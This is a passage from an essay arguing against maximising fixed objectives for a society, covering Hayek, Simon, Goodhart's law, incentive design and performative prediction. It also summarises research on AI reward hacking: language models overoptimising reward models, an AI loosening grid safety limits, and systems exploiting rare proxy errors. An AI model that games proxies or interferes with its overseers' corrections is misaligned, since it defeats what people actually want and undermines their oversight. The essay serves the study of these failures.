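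Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could collect the facts that such a plan requires. A shipper knows which lorries are travelling half empty this week, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and it may be out of date before it reaches the planners. Prices let people act on facts they have never heard of. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and factories all over the world use less of it, though few of their managers know why the price rose. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) stresses that Hayek's claim is about what any single mind can know, and is not just a complaint that planning is inefficient.

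Computers clearly help with some of the problem. Suppose that making a unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity, and generating a unit of electricity takes a fifth of a unit of steel. If households want 90 units of electricity, the economy has to produce E units of electricity and S units of steel, where

E = 90 + 0.5S and S = 0.2E

The answer is 100 units of electricity and 20 of steel. Modern computers can solve the same kind of equations for a very large number of products. Hayek's argument is about where the planner gets the 90, the 0.5 and the 0.2.

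Dispersed information doesn't always rule out central calculation. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of an election, in which millions of people hold the information and one commission adds it up. AI may also make it possible to centralise knowledge that people can't easily report. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI weakens Hayek's case by turning know-how into data that a head office can copy and by processing far more data than a human manager could. They suggest that Walmart's analysts, with sales records from every till, may now know more about a customer's taste in ice cream than a local shopkeeper does.

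Their model has a head office and two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. Coordination by head office multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could produce alone. If local knowledge isn't an obstacle, central ownership is better whenever λ > 1 + 3α. With α at 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60 per cent. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, it is better for them to own the cafés. Once AI makes that knowledge transferable, the first result applies again and head office should take over. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, Goldfarb thinks the paper is right to draw attention to the possibility that AI will centralise power.

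Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with markets in simulated economies of 150 sectors. The score combined eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution. The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for a simple market and 0.27 for an improved one. The planner also won under every set of weights tested, so disagreement about those weights wouldn't have changed the result. However, the design heavily favoured the planner. There were only 140 firms for the 150 sectors, and in a typical run about 41 per cent of sectors had no firm. The planner knew which inputs each industry needed, while the firms made no use of this information. Fernández Salguero points out these flaws and treats the results as a test of the software rather than as evidence for planning.

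The simulation also left out discovery, since nobody in it could invent a product or find a better way to make one. More computing power doesn't overcome this part of Hayek's argument. In a later essay, which Carissimo and Korecki cite, Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody could have predicted, because they depend on choices people haven't made yet. When a café owner invents a dish, no database contains the customers' opinion of it. The economist Daron Acemoglu likewise reads Hayek as concerned with creating information as much as with using it, in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (Project Syndicate, reprinted in Addis Fortune, 2026).

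A central planner could also experiment, by letting a few cafés try the dish and copying it if it sells, so Hayek's argument doesn't establish that only markets can discover things. But a planner who experiments no longer assumes that it has all the facts at the start. Some facts about welfare also have to be discovered, because people often don't know how much they would value a way of life until they have tried it. An AI system that learned their values from their writing would know only what they had already come to care about.

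### Planning without final goals

Simon thought planners should expect goals to change as they carry out their plans. His chapter on social planning, added to the 1981 edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, is partly about designing without final goals. He compared planning to painting in oils, where each patch of paint changes the pattern on the canvas and the new pattern gives the painter ideas that weren't part of the original intention. His example from politics was the rebuilding of central Pittsburgh, which began after the Second World War. Critics argued about whether the new buildings were attractive, but Simon thought it mattered more that the project had shown residents that their city centre could be pleasant and useful. This changed what they wanted, and further building followed.

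Simon saw what we call final goals as criteria for choosing the conditions we leave to the next generation, which will have goals of its own. He therefore recommended leaving future decision-makers as many options as possible and avoiding commitments they can't undo. He also thought people could search sensibly with no goal more definite than finding something interesting.

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, whose work on machine learning Carissimo and Korecki discuss, make a similar case for following what is interesting. In their example, a robot learning to walk is scored on the distance it travels. Falling on its face scores better than standing still, while learning to bend its legs earns nothing at first. This argument is weaker than Simon's, because what people wanted in Pittsburgh changed, whereas the robot's objective isn't at fault. A robot that walks well still travels furthest,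 and a more powerful optimiser might find that solution.

It can be hard to tell whether people have changed their goals or only their beliefs. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many democracies that had treated privacy as almost inviolable came to regard refusing to share health data as irresponsible. But someone who had always valued a large number of lives above privacy would have made the same switch without any change in values. Stockholm's congestion charge raises the same question. Most residents opposed it before a seven-month trial in 2006. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth during the trial, a narrow majority in the city then voted to keep the charge, and by 2011 about 70 per cent of residents supported it. Some of those who changed their minds had probably learned that the charge worked better than they expected,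 while others may have discovered how much they liked quieter streets.

An optimiser with a fixed objective can improve its forecasts of what a charge will do, but it can't change how much weight it gives to each effect. If the objective gave quiet streets almost no weight in 2005, it will still do so in 2011, however much residents have come to value them. A government that had fixed its objective in 1800 would probably have given little weight to the welfare of women and none to that of enslaved people.

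The best reply is an objective that updates itself, such as satisfying whatever people want at the time. But somebody still has to decide whether people's present wants count for more than their future ones. An optimiser could also do very well on this objective by teaching people to want less. To rule that out, the objective would have to include a rule about which ways of changing people's minds are acceptable, and people also disagree about that and revise their views on it.

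The United States has tried to state its goals many times. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) lists some of the attempts, beginning with *Goals for Americans*, the report of a commission that President Eisenhower set up. The Committee for Economic Development, the Brookings Institution and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences produced follow-up studies, and President Nixon created a National Goals Research Staff. Federal officials also tried a budgeting system that required them to spell out the outcomes they wanted. Systems of social indicators, which Rittel and Webber regard as substitutes for statements of what people want, came later. None of these efforts produced a lasting, agreed objective, though this doesn't prove that one is impossible.

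Even if every adult in a country accepted the same objective this year, that wouldn't settle the matter, because their children wouldn't have been asked and the adults would go on learning. The claim that no objective should be final is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that none exists, and it is enough to support the argument against a fixed objective. A society could still do a lot of optimising, provided that people can change the objective later.

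Revising a society's objective also has drawbacks. A railway can take twenty years to build, and people save for retirement based on promises made decades earlier, so a government that rewrote its objective every year would waste money and break promises people had relied on. Some rules, such as a ban on torture, should also be hard to change, so that a frightened majority can't drop them in a crisis. But a ban on torture is a limit rather than an objective, and a society can keep it permanently while revising nearly everything else.

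## What maximising a proxy does to the values it omits

Premise 3 is that maximising an incomplete proxy for welfare damages the things the proxy leaves out. People often react to a measure in ways that make the damage worse, but the damage can happen even if every official is honest and nobody behaves differently because of the measure.

### A town and its river

Suppose that a town has €12 million a year. It spends x million on clinics, y million on schools, and z million on cleaning the river that supplies its drinking water. Its welfare is

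W = x·y·z

so no amount of spending on two of these makes up for spending nothing on the third. The council has good figures for clinics and schools but none for the river, so it tries to maximise the proxy P = x·y. At first, it has €4 million that it isn't using.

| Clinics | Schools | River | Unused | Proxy P | Welfare W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 64 |
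| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 | 30.25 | 30.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

The council first spends the unused money on clinics and schools, which quadruples both the proxy P and welfare. After that, it can raise P only by taking money from the river. P peaks at 36, when the town has the best clinics and schools it can afford but its water is undrinkable.

The early success is misleading because welfare is exactly four times P as long as the river gets €4 million. A statistician who studied those years would find a perfect correlation and predict a welfare of 144 when P reaches 36. More data from the same years wouldn't help, because spending on the river never changed. The first cuts to the river do little harm. Moving €100,000 from the river to clinics and schools lowers welfare only from 64 to 63.97, while moving the last million lowers it by 30.25.

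The result depends on when the council stops. If it stops at P = 16, it has found the best budget. At P = 25 it has passed the best budget, but the town is still three times as well off as at the start. The town is worse off than at the start only once P passes about 33. A council that could spend only the unused money would therefore do a lot of good with this proxy, but one that could redirect every euro, and kept going, would ruin the town.

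The river happened to start with exactly the right budget. If it had started with €5 million, and the council had already put everything else into clinics and schools, moving €1 million away from the river would have raised welfare from 61.25 to 64. Taking resources from an omitted value isn't always a mistake, but the council can't tell from P when it becomes one.

### When an omission does harm

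*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The person's utility increases with each of the L attributes, and the proxy increases with each of the J it includes. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The robot pushes the proxy towards its maximum, and nobody changes the proxy along the way.

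Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if even one euro were still allocated to the river, the robot could move it to the clinics and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

That might not matter much if the floor is high. The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility ends up below any level one cares to name:

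- For every utility level u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, if the robot changes the world enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. Without it, a robot could maximise some incomplete proxy while the person's utility kept returning to a decent level.

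In the town example, the loss of welfare shrinks or disappears if any one of the assumptions fails. If the proxy included the river with the right weight, maximising it would maximise welfare. Even a rough weight would help a lot, since maximising x·y·√z would give the river €2.4 million and leave welfare at 55. If rain cleaned the river for free, the council could maximise P without harming the water. If welfare were x + y + z, extra clinics could make up for a dirty river, and a budget of 6, 6 and 0 would be as good as 4, 4 and 4. If the law guaranteed the river €3 million, welfare would be 60.75, only slightly below the best possible.

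Premise 3 is therefore too strong. It holds for values that compete with the measured ones for resources, that nothing else can replace, and that can fall a long way. Clean water and sleep probably meet all three conditions, but many things a proxy leaves out don't.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the site starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each for the other two, a total of 17.6. If the designers maximise only revenue and engagement, keeping them equal, the total rises to 20 and then falls to 14.1 by the time diversity and wellbeing reach zero. A gain in one value can make up for a loss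 in another, but each extra unit of revenue takes more away from the rest than the one before. The total eventually falls whichever two of the four the designers maximise.

### Freezing, switching off and updating

The paper's remedies depend on sensitivity, which is roughly the extra welfare from spending a little more on an attribute. At the start, the town gained 8 units of welfare per million spent on clinics or schools and 4 per million spent on the river, so the council's proxy included the two things that most needed money. With €4 million for each, all three rates were 16. By the time the river had only €2 million, its rate was 25 and the clinics' rate was 10, so the council had kept an initially good proxy for too long.

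One remedy is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in a suitable proxy is then an equal gain in utility. The town would stop at 4, 4 and 4. However, a town whose river started with €2 million could do no better than 5, 5 and 2, because it could never give the river more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to stop a robot from affecting the many things that nobody has listed.

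An off switch alone guarantees very little. Between inspections, a badly behaved robot might ruin the river to gain the clinics a few euros. In the worst case, the person's best choice is to switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing.

The person can do better with an efficient robot, one that takes from the omitted attributes only as much as it needs to raise the proxy. The person builds the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, lets the robot make a small change, and then updates the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step raises utility, as long as the robot doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to keep up. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, and it also requires that the robot not interfere with the updates.

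Combining the two ideas leads to the best possible state, provided that returns diminish and costs rise in the usual way. At each step, the robot trades off only the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the rest fixed. Starting from a budget of €5 million, €5 million and €2 million, the council would hold schools at €5 million and split the other €7 million equally between clinics and the river, which raises welfare from 50 to 61.25. It would then hold the river at €3.5 million and split the rest equally between clinics and schools, which raises welfare to 63.2. Repeating these steps brings welfare closer to its maximum of 64.

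The council can do this without writing down a complete objective, but it has to know what matters most at the moment, so somebody still has to notice the river.

### How much a safe objective would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much an objective would have to include for a very capable AI system to maximise it safely. They consider fixed objectives that score only outcomes, and give the example of a company that tells an AI system to reduce power cuts. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the system loosens the limits. This reduces power cuts but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. The company could correct this fault once it noticed, but there are too many possible faults to rule out in advance.

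They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety level s. This level is lower than what a system acting at random would achieve, since such a system lacks the skill to do much harm. It is higher than what a skilled system would typically achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. Let q be the average value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation, and let p be the highest chance that any particular outcome will turn out to be attainable. A safe objective must then contain at least

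(1/p) × [s·log₂(s/q) + (1 − s)·log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about what people want.

If s is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the requirement is about 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. If p is instead one in a trillion, it is about 300 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one acceptable future for a coding system might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of futures. But nobody has measured p or q, so the theorem doesn't establish that the requirement is out of reach.

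The theorem also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

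They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information an objective is allowed to contain, some limited amount of optimisation for some objective is better than having no optimiser. The proof doesn't give a way to find that amount.

### Choosing by a noisy score

The council's proxy measured clinics and schools perfectly. Most measures also contain errors, and someone who picks the option with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high.

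Suppose that a ministry scores proposals, and that each score is the proposal's true value plus an error. The values and errors are independent, and both follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same variance. A proposal that scores 4 is then worth 2 on average, because half of an unusual score is luck. In general, the share of the score that is real is

variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

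The ministry will be disappointed, but it still does better than it would by picking a proposal at random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this disappointment to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the prize is worth.

Now suppose that a second ministry has a measure that is exactly right for 999 proposals out of 1,000. For the remaining one, a typing error adds a random amount of up to a million points. If true values have a standard deviation of 1, the two ministries can expect the following from the proposal with the highest score:

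| Proposals to choose from | Average value with bell-curve errors | Average value with rare typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The second measure is better for choosing among 100 proposals but useless for choosing among 10,000, because the winning proposal would almost certainly have won through a typing error. A spot check of 20 proposals would probably find no errors.

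*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. Errors are heavy-tailed if large errors become rare more slowly than they would under any exponential curve. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, and extremely valuable proposals are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. As the ministry raises the score it requires, the average value of the proposals that pass falls back to the average for all proposals, so the gain from selection vanishes. If the errors are independent of value but have light enough tails, as bell-curve errors do, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the proposals that pass rises without limit.

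Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker ones that sound reasonable may not be enough. In a counterexample from the same paper, values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exact for proposals more than one standard deviation from the average. For the rest, its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The measure is right on average at every level of value, yet nearly all the highest scores go to ordinary proposals with lucky errors, because a lucky error of 7 is far more common than a proposal truly worth 8. The proposals that passed would be worth less than 1 on average, however high the ministry set its required score.

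Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when errors depend on value. They use the name Goodhart's law even when nobody reacts to the measure, and distinguish four results of pushing a proxy to its limit:

- **None:** the proxy stays correlated with the goal among the top scorers, and the goal reaches its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation among the top scorers fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
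- **Weak:** the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the goal falls to its minimum.

They prove that the effect is benign when value and error together follow a bell curve and value varies more than error. Without the second condition, a higher score can go with lower value. For example, if error had four times the variance of value, and a covariance with it of −1.5, each extra point of score would go with a quarter of a point less value. But that measure would be negatively correlated with value from the start, so an ordinary check would probably expose it.

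Their example of a strong effect has heavy-tailed errors that are largest for the least valuable options, much as the most worthless investment schemes may promise the highest returns. The higher the score an investor demands, the closer the average value gets to zero. In this example the goal falls faster when the errors have lighter tails. This reverses the usual pattern, in which heavier tails make the effect worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had found that pattern for independent errors, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) repeats it. Judging whether a proxy is safe to maximise therefore requires knowing which options it overrates as well as how large its errors get.

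### Over-optimisation in language models

Researchers can observe over-optimisation in language models, where they can repeat the same choice thousands of times. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its scores to improve a chatbot. Because asking people is expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in their place. They trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies.

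The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. As n increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gain in gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from what it would originally have written. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Proxies with more parameters or more training data reached higher peaks.

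Bell-curve errors that are independent of true value can't explain the fall, because with such errors more selection always helps. Heavy-tailed errors may not explain it either, since Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two public reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that error and value are linked, because the answers a proxy overrates most may have features that people dislike.

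Later studies found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for school mathematics problems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines in training methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that the more candidate actions a robot considers, the more it favours ones with inflated scores.

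Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true reward in best-of-n changes direction at most once as the number of answers grows. Once it has risen and begun to fall, considering more answers won't raise it again. They describe this rise and fall as inevitable, but their theorem also allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

### How far to push

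The turning point depends partly on how much the proxy's designers know about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of pairs of answers, with a large gold model again standing in for people. The highest gain reachable with a proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only 40 per cent. The plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Their theory implies that a developer risks over-optimising if the number of answers to choose from grows faster than roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

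Khalaf and colleagues find the turning point directly, by scoring a sample of answers with both the proxy and a better measure that takes more resources to run. They also test soft selection, which sometimes picks an answer with a lower score. In one experiment, they made the proxy misleading for only the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, well-tuned soft selection produced about 10 per cent more true reward than always picking the top-scoring answer. Soft selection helped the robots only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and completing the task under every type of error.

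*From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of atypical answers. With this change, accuracy on the mathematics problems kept improving as the number of answers increased. The same reasoning supports Lindblom's preference for policies close to current ones, because forecasts are least reliable for policies unlike any a government has tried.

However, staying close to familiar behaviour isn't always enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while hardly changing its overall behaviour. Suppose it acts normally 99,999 times out of 100,000 and exploits an error worth a million points the other time. Its average score rises by 10, but nobody is better off.

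*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that these problems don't make every proxy harmful, and recommends testing each one under the pressure it will face in use. For the town, that would mean cutting the river's budget slightly and testing the water before cutting further. A government can run such tests, or audit a sample of places in depth, only for values it knows about. It also can't discard a bad result as easily as a researcher can discard a bad answer. It therefore has good reason to stop well before the proxy reaches its maximum, even while every figure it collects is still improving.

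## How people respond when a measure becomes a target

The council that ruined its river acted honestly and used accurate figures. Suppose it now pays head teachers according to their pupils' test results. Some will improve teaching, some will drop music to make time for test practice, and a few may change pupils' answers. Premise 4 is about these reactions, which can make a measure unreliable even if it was reliable before anything depended on it.

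### Campbell, Goodhart and Lucas

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, wanted governments to try out reforms as experiments and measure the results. But in a paper from the mid-1970s, he warned that the more officials rely on a statistic to make decisions, the more reason people have to falsify it, and the more that reliance damages the activity the statistic describes.

Some US cities, for example, judged their police by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise this share by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case, which made the statistic misleading. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some that the burglar probably hadn't committed, which corrupted criminal justice as well as the statistic. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. One of his better comparisons came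 from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote counts, even though the city had elaborate safeguards for its elections and almost none for its census. Votes had long decided who got jobs and money, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently.

Goodhart's law began as a joke about monetary policy. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reprinted reference entry, the economist Charles Goodhart explains that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Each bank chose, from several measures of money, the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between these measures and income had broken down, and the chosen measures seemed to have failed worst. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is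 placed upon it for control purposes".

Goodhart had seen this happen at the Bank of England, where his research had found a stable link between income, interest rates and a broad measure of money that included savings deposits. The Bank used this finding to help justify lifting its limits on lending in 1971. Banks then competed so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the loan in another. Broad money grew rapidly, and Goodhart's equation failed within a couple of years. From late 1973 the Bank at times penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, and banks learned to move business to places where it didn't count. When the Bank dropped the penalties in 1980, broad money rose by nearly 5 per cent in a month, more than twice what the Bank's economists had predicted.

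The American economist Robert Lucas published a more general argument in 1976. Economists at the time estimated from past data how firms and households responded to policy, and used the estimates to predict what a new policy would do. Lucas objected that people's responses depend on what they expect the government to do next, so estimates made under the old policy may not apply under the new one.

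If a machine sells for €100 and loses 15 per cent of its value in a year, and interest is 14 per cent, a year's use costs a firm €29. A permanent tax credit of 10 per cent cuts the price of every machine to €90 and the cost of a year's use to €26.10. If the credit lasts for this year only, the firm pays €90 plus €12.60 in interest and ends the year with a machine that would cost €85 to replace, so the year's use costs €17.60. The temporary credit saves the firm €11.40 and the permanent one €2.90, so an economist who had studied only permanent credits would badly underestimate how much firms would buy under a temporary one. In Lucas's example, where the credit is typically available for one year and then absent for five, the effect is about 4.5 times what the standard method implied.

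Nobody cheats in Lucas's example, and the government hasn't set a target. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is broader, because the authorities react too. Once they announce a target, they want to be seen to hit it and may ignore manipulation that helps them claim success. Campbell was more concerned with damage to the activity being measured. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, treats both laws as the social counterpart of reward hacking by AI systems, and gives the example of researchers who split their findings into many thin papers because universities count publications.

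The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which was that patterns tend to collapse when they are used for control. He based his claim on limited observation, and the oil shock of 1973 would have disturbed the figures he studied regardless of any target. Part of the collapse may also be a winner's curse, since the chosen measure's steady record was probably partly luck and might not have lasted anyway.

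Luck wouldn't make the targeted measure worse than the others, though, and there is some evidence that people treated it differently. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes Andersen's comparison of developed economies, which found that in each country the targeted measure of money behaved unlike the rest. The Lucas critique has less support. In 1995 the economists Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the many papers that cited it and found very little evidence that it explained why actual models had failed.

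### When the search changes what it searches

All these cases fit what Carissimo and Korecki call the process limit, which applies when the search changes the set of options or the objective function. They imagine someone looking for the heaviest fish in an aquarium by lifting the fish out one by one and weighing them. Some fish swim about in agitation, others defecate and others overeat, so their weights change during the search.

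Unlike the fish, students who take the SAT, the American university entrance exam, are trying to influence the result. The exam gives them new things to do, such as practising its format or cheating. Carissimo and Korecki add that richer families can pay for tutoring, so the score comes to reflect wealth as well as ability. They count this as a change in f, though the universities may still want the same thing as before and just have a worse measure of it. Values would change more clearly in a school where, after twenty years of working for bonuses, teachers had come to believe that good results were the purpose of education and few people were left to object.

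### Why the best bonus may be zero

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom asked how much an employer should pay for results when only some of the work produces measurable results. One of their examples is a teacher whose students are tested on basic skills but not on the curiosity and clear thinking the teacher also teaches.

A simple version of their model needs three numbers. An extra hour on tested skills is worth b₁ to the pupils, an extra hour on untested skills is worth b₂, and each hour that the teacher adds to tested skills takes k hours away from untested ones. An extra hour on tested skills therefore has a net value of b₁ − k·b₂. If the school pays a bonus for each such hour, as judged from the test results, the teacher will add hours until the next one is more trouble than the bonus is worth. The school would like the teacher to stop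 when the next hour is more trouble than its net value. The teacher stops at the right point if

bonus = b₁ − k·b₂

If b₁ is €30 and b₂ is €40, and the untested work doesn't suffer, the best bonus is the full €30. If each extra hour takes half an hour from untested skills, the best bonus falls to €10. If it takes three-quarters of an hour, the best bonus is zero, because the pupils lose as much as they gain. When results depend partly on luck and teachers dislike risk, a positive bonus should be smaller still.

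Work on one task can also lead to more work on the other. If an hour of reading practice leads the teacher to do an extra half hour of untested work, say because discussing books becomes easier, k is minus a half and the best bonus is €50. The best bonus could therefore be large for one subject and zero for another, even with the same test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for workers who don't care how they divide their time. Suppose a teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and will divide those hours however the school asks. If the school adds a bonus of even one cent for tested skills, the teacher earns most by spending all 40 hours on them. If the tested skills are worthless without the untested skills, the best bonus is zero, even if the test is perfectly accurate and the teacher doesn't mind risk.

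The school in this model maximises value for its pupils, after allowing for teachers' effort, and it does so by rewarding test scores weakly or not at all. So even someone who rejects every other premise of the argument against optimising a society has a reason not to maximise a measure.

The model depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do some good work without a bonus. Where they won't, a fixed salary gets very little good work from them. A school also can't calculate the best bonus without knowing how much an hour spent on curiosity is worth, and comparisons like this make a complete objective hard to write. But the school may still be able to tell whether test practice is crowding out something important.

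Fast-food chains offer some evidence that employers think this way. At the time of the paper, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit reward for sales or profit, although the restaurants were otherwise much alike. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the difference arises because a franchisee who neglects the building or the restaurant's reputation bears the loss in the value of the business, whereas a salaried manager with a big sales bonus could neglect both at the company's expense.

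They also suggest changing the jobs instead of the pay. If one teacher teaches basic skills and another teaches everything else, the school can reward the first for test results without tempting the second to abandon the untested work. Some work can't be divided this way, such as surgery, where a surgeon can't leave care and courtesy to a colleague.

### Models that learn from their own effects

The measures so far stayed the same while people adapted to them, but many organisations update their measures as new data come in. A bank, for example, predicts which borrowers will default, charges the riskier ones more interest, and then refits its model using data on who defaulted. But the higher interest may have caused some of the defaults. In 2020 the computer scientists Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced a theory of such cases, which they called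 performative prediction.

Let D(θ) be the data that appear when the bank uses model θ. The model θ is performatively stable if no other model fits D(θ) better, so refitting returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if its error on D(θ) is no larger than the error any other model θ′ would have on D(θ′), the data that θ′ would produce.

Suppose that 2 per cent of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast no defaults, and that each percentage point on the forecast raises the interest rate enough to add 0.6 points to the default rate. The bank starts with a forecast of 2 per cent, and 3.2 per cent default. It raises the forecast to 3.2 per cent, and 3.9 per cent default. If it keeps updating the forecast this way, both figures converge on 5 per cent. The forecast then matches the default rate exactly, but three-fifths of the defaults happen because the forecast raised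 the interest rate, and the bank can't see this in its records.

Even a bank that cares only about prediction errors could do better than the stable forecast, which has an average squared error of 0.048. If the bank forecast that nobody would default, it would be wrong about 2 per cent of borrowers, and its average squared error would be 0.020. The bank never finds this forecast by refitting, because it compares models only on data produced under the current model.

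Refitting converges here because people react mildly. If each extra point on the forecast added 1.2 points to the default rate, every update would raise the forecast again until everyone defaulted. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives the usual condition for convergence: the data must not be too sensitive to the model, relative to how sharply the model's error rises away from its minimum. When reactions are strong, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a random mixture of models can be stable in such cases, but a bank using one would choose its lending rule at random, and borrowers may object to that.

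The same idea appears much earlier in economics, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* traces it to work on forecasting in 1928. In 1954, Simon asked whether a pollster could publish a correct election forecast if voters reacted to it, and proved that under fairly mild conditions at least one such forecast exists. Publishing it might still change who wins.

More recent work suggests that learning from such data is harder than it seemed. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider a decision-maker who sees only some of the outcomes, as a bank does when it learns nothing about the people it turned away. They show that refitting on the observed cases alone can distort the procedure and remove the guarantee that it will settle. If the decision-maker knows a plausible range for the missing outcomes, planning for the worst case in that range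 keeps the result within a bounded distance of the true stable point. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample confirm the predictions while everyone else defies them. They illustrate their results with data from one application, the use of predictions to assign people to job training.

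### Cheating and learning in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began to attach serious consequences to a standardised test of reading and maths. Schools with too many low scores went on probation, and pupils in some grades had to reach a minimum score to move up. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers or administrators who had responded by cheating. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on the test between 1993 and 2000.

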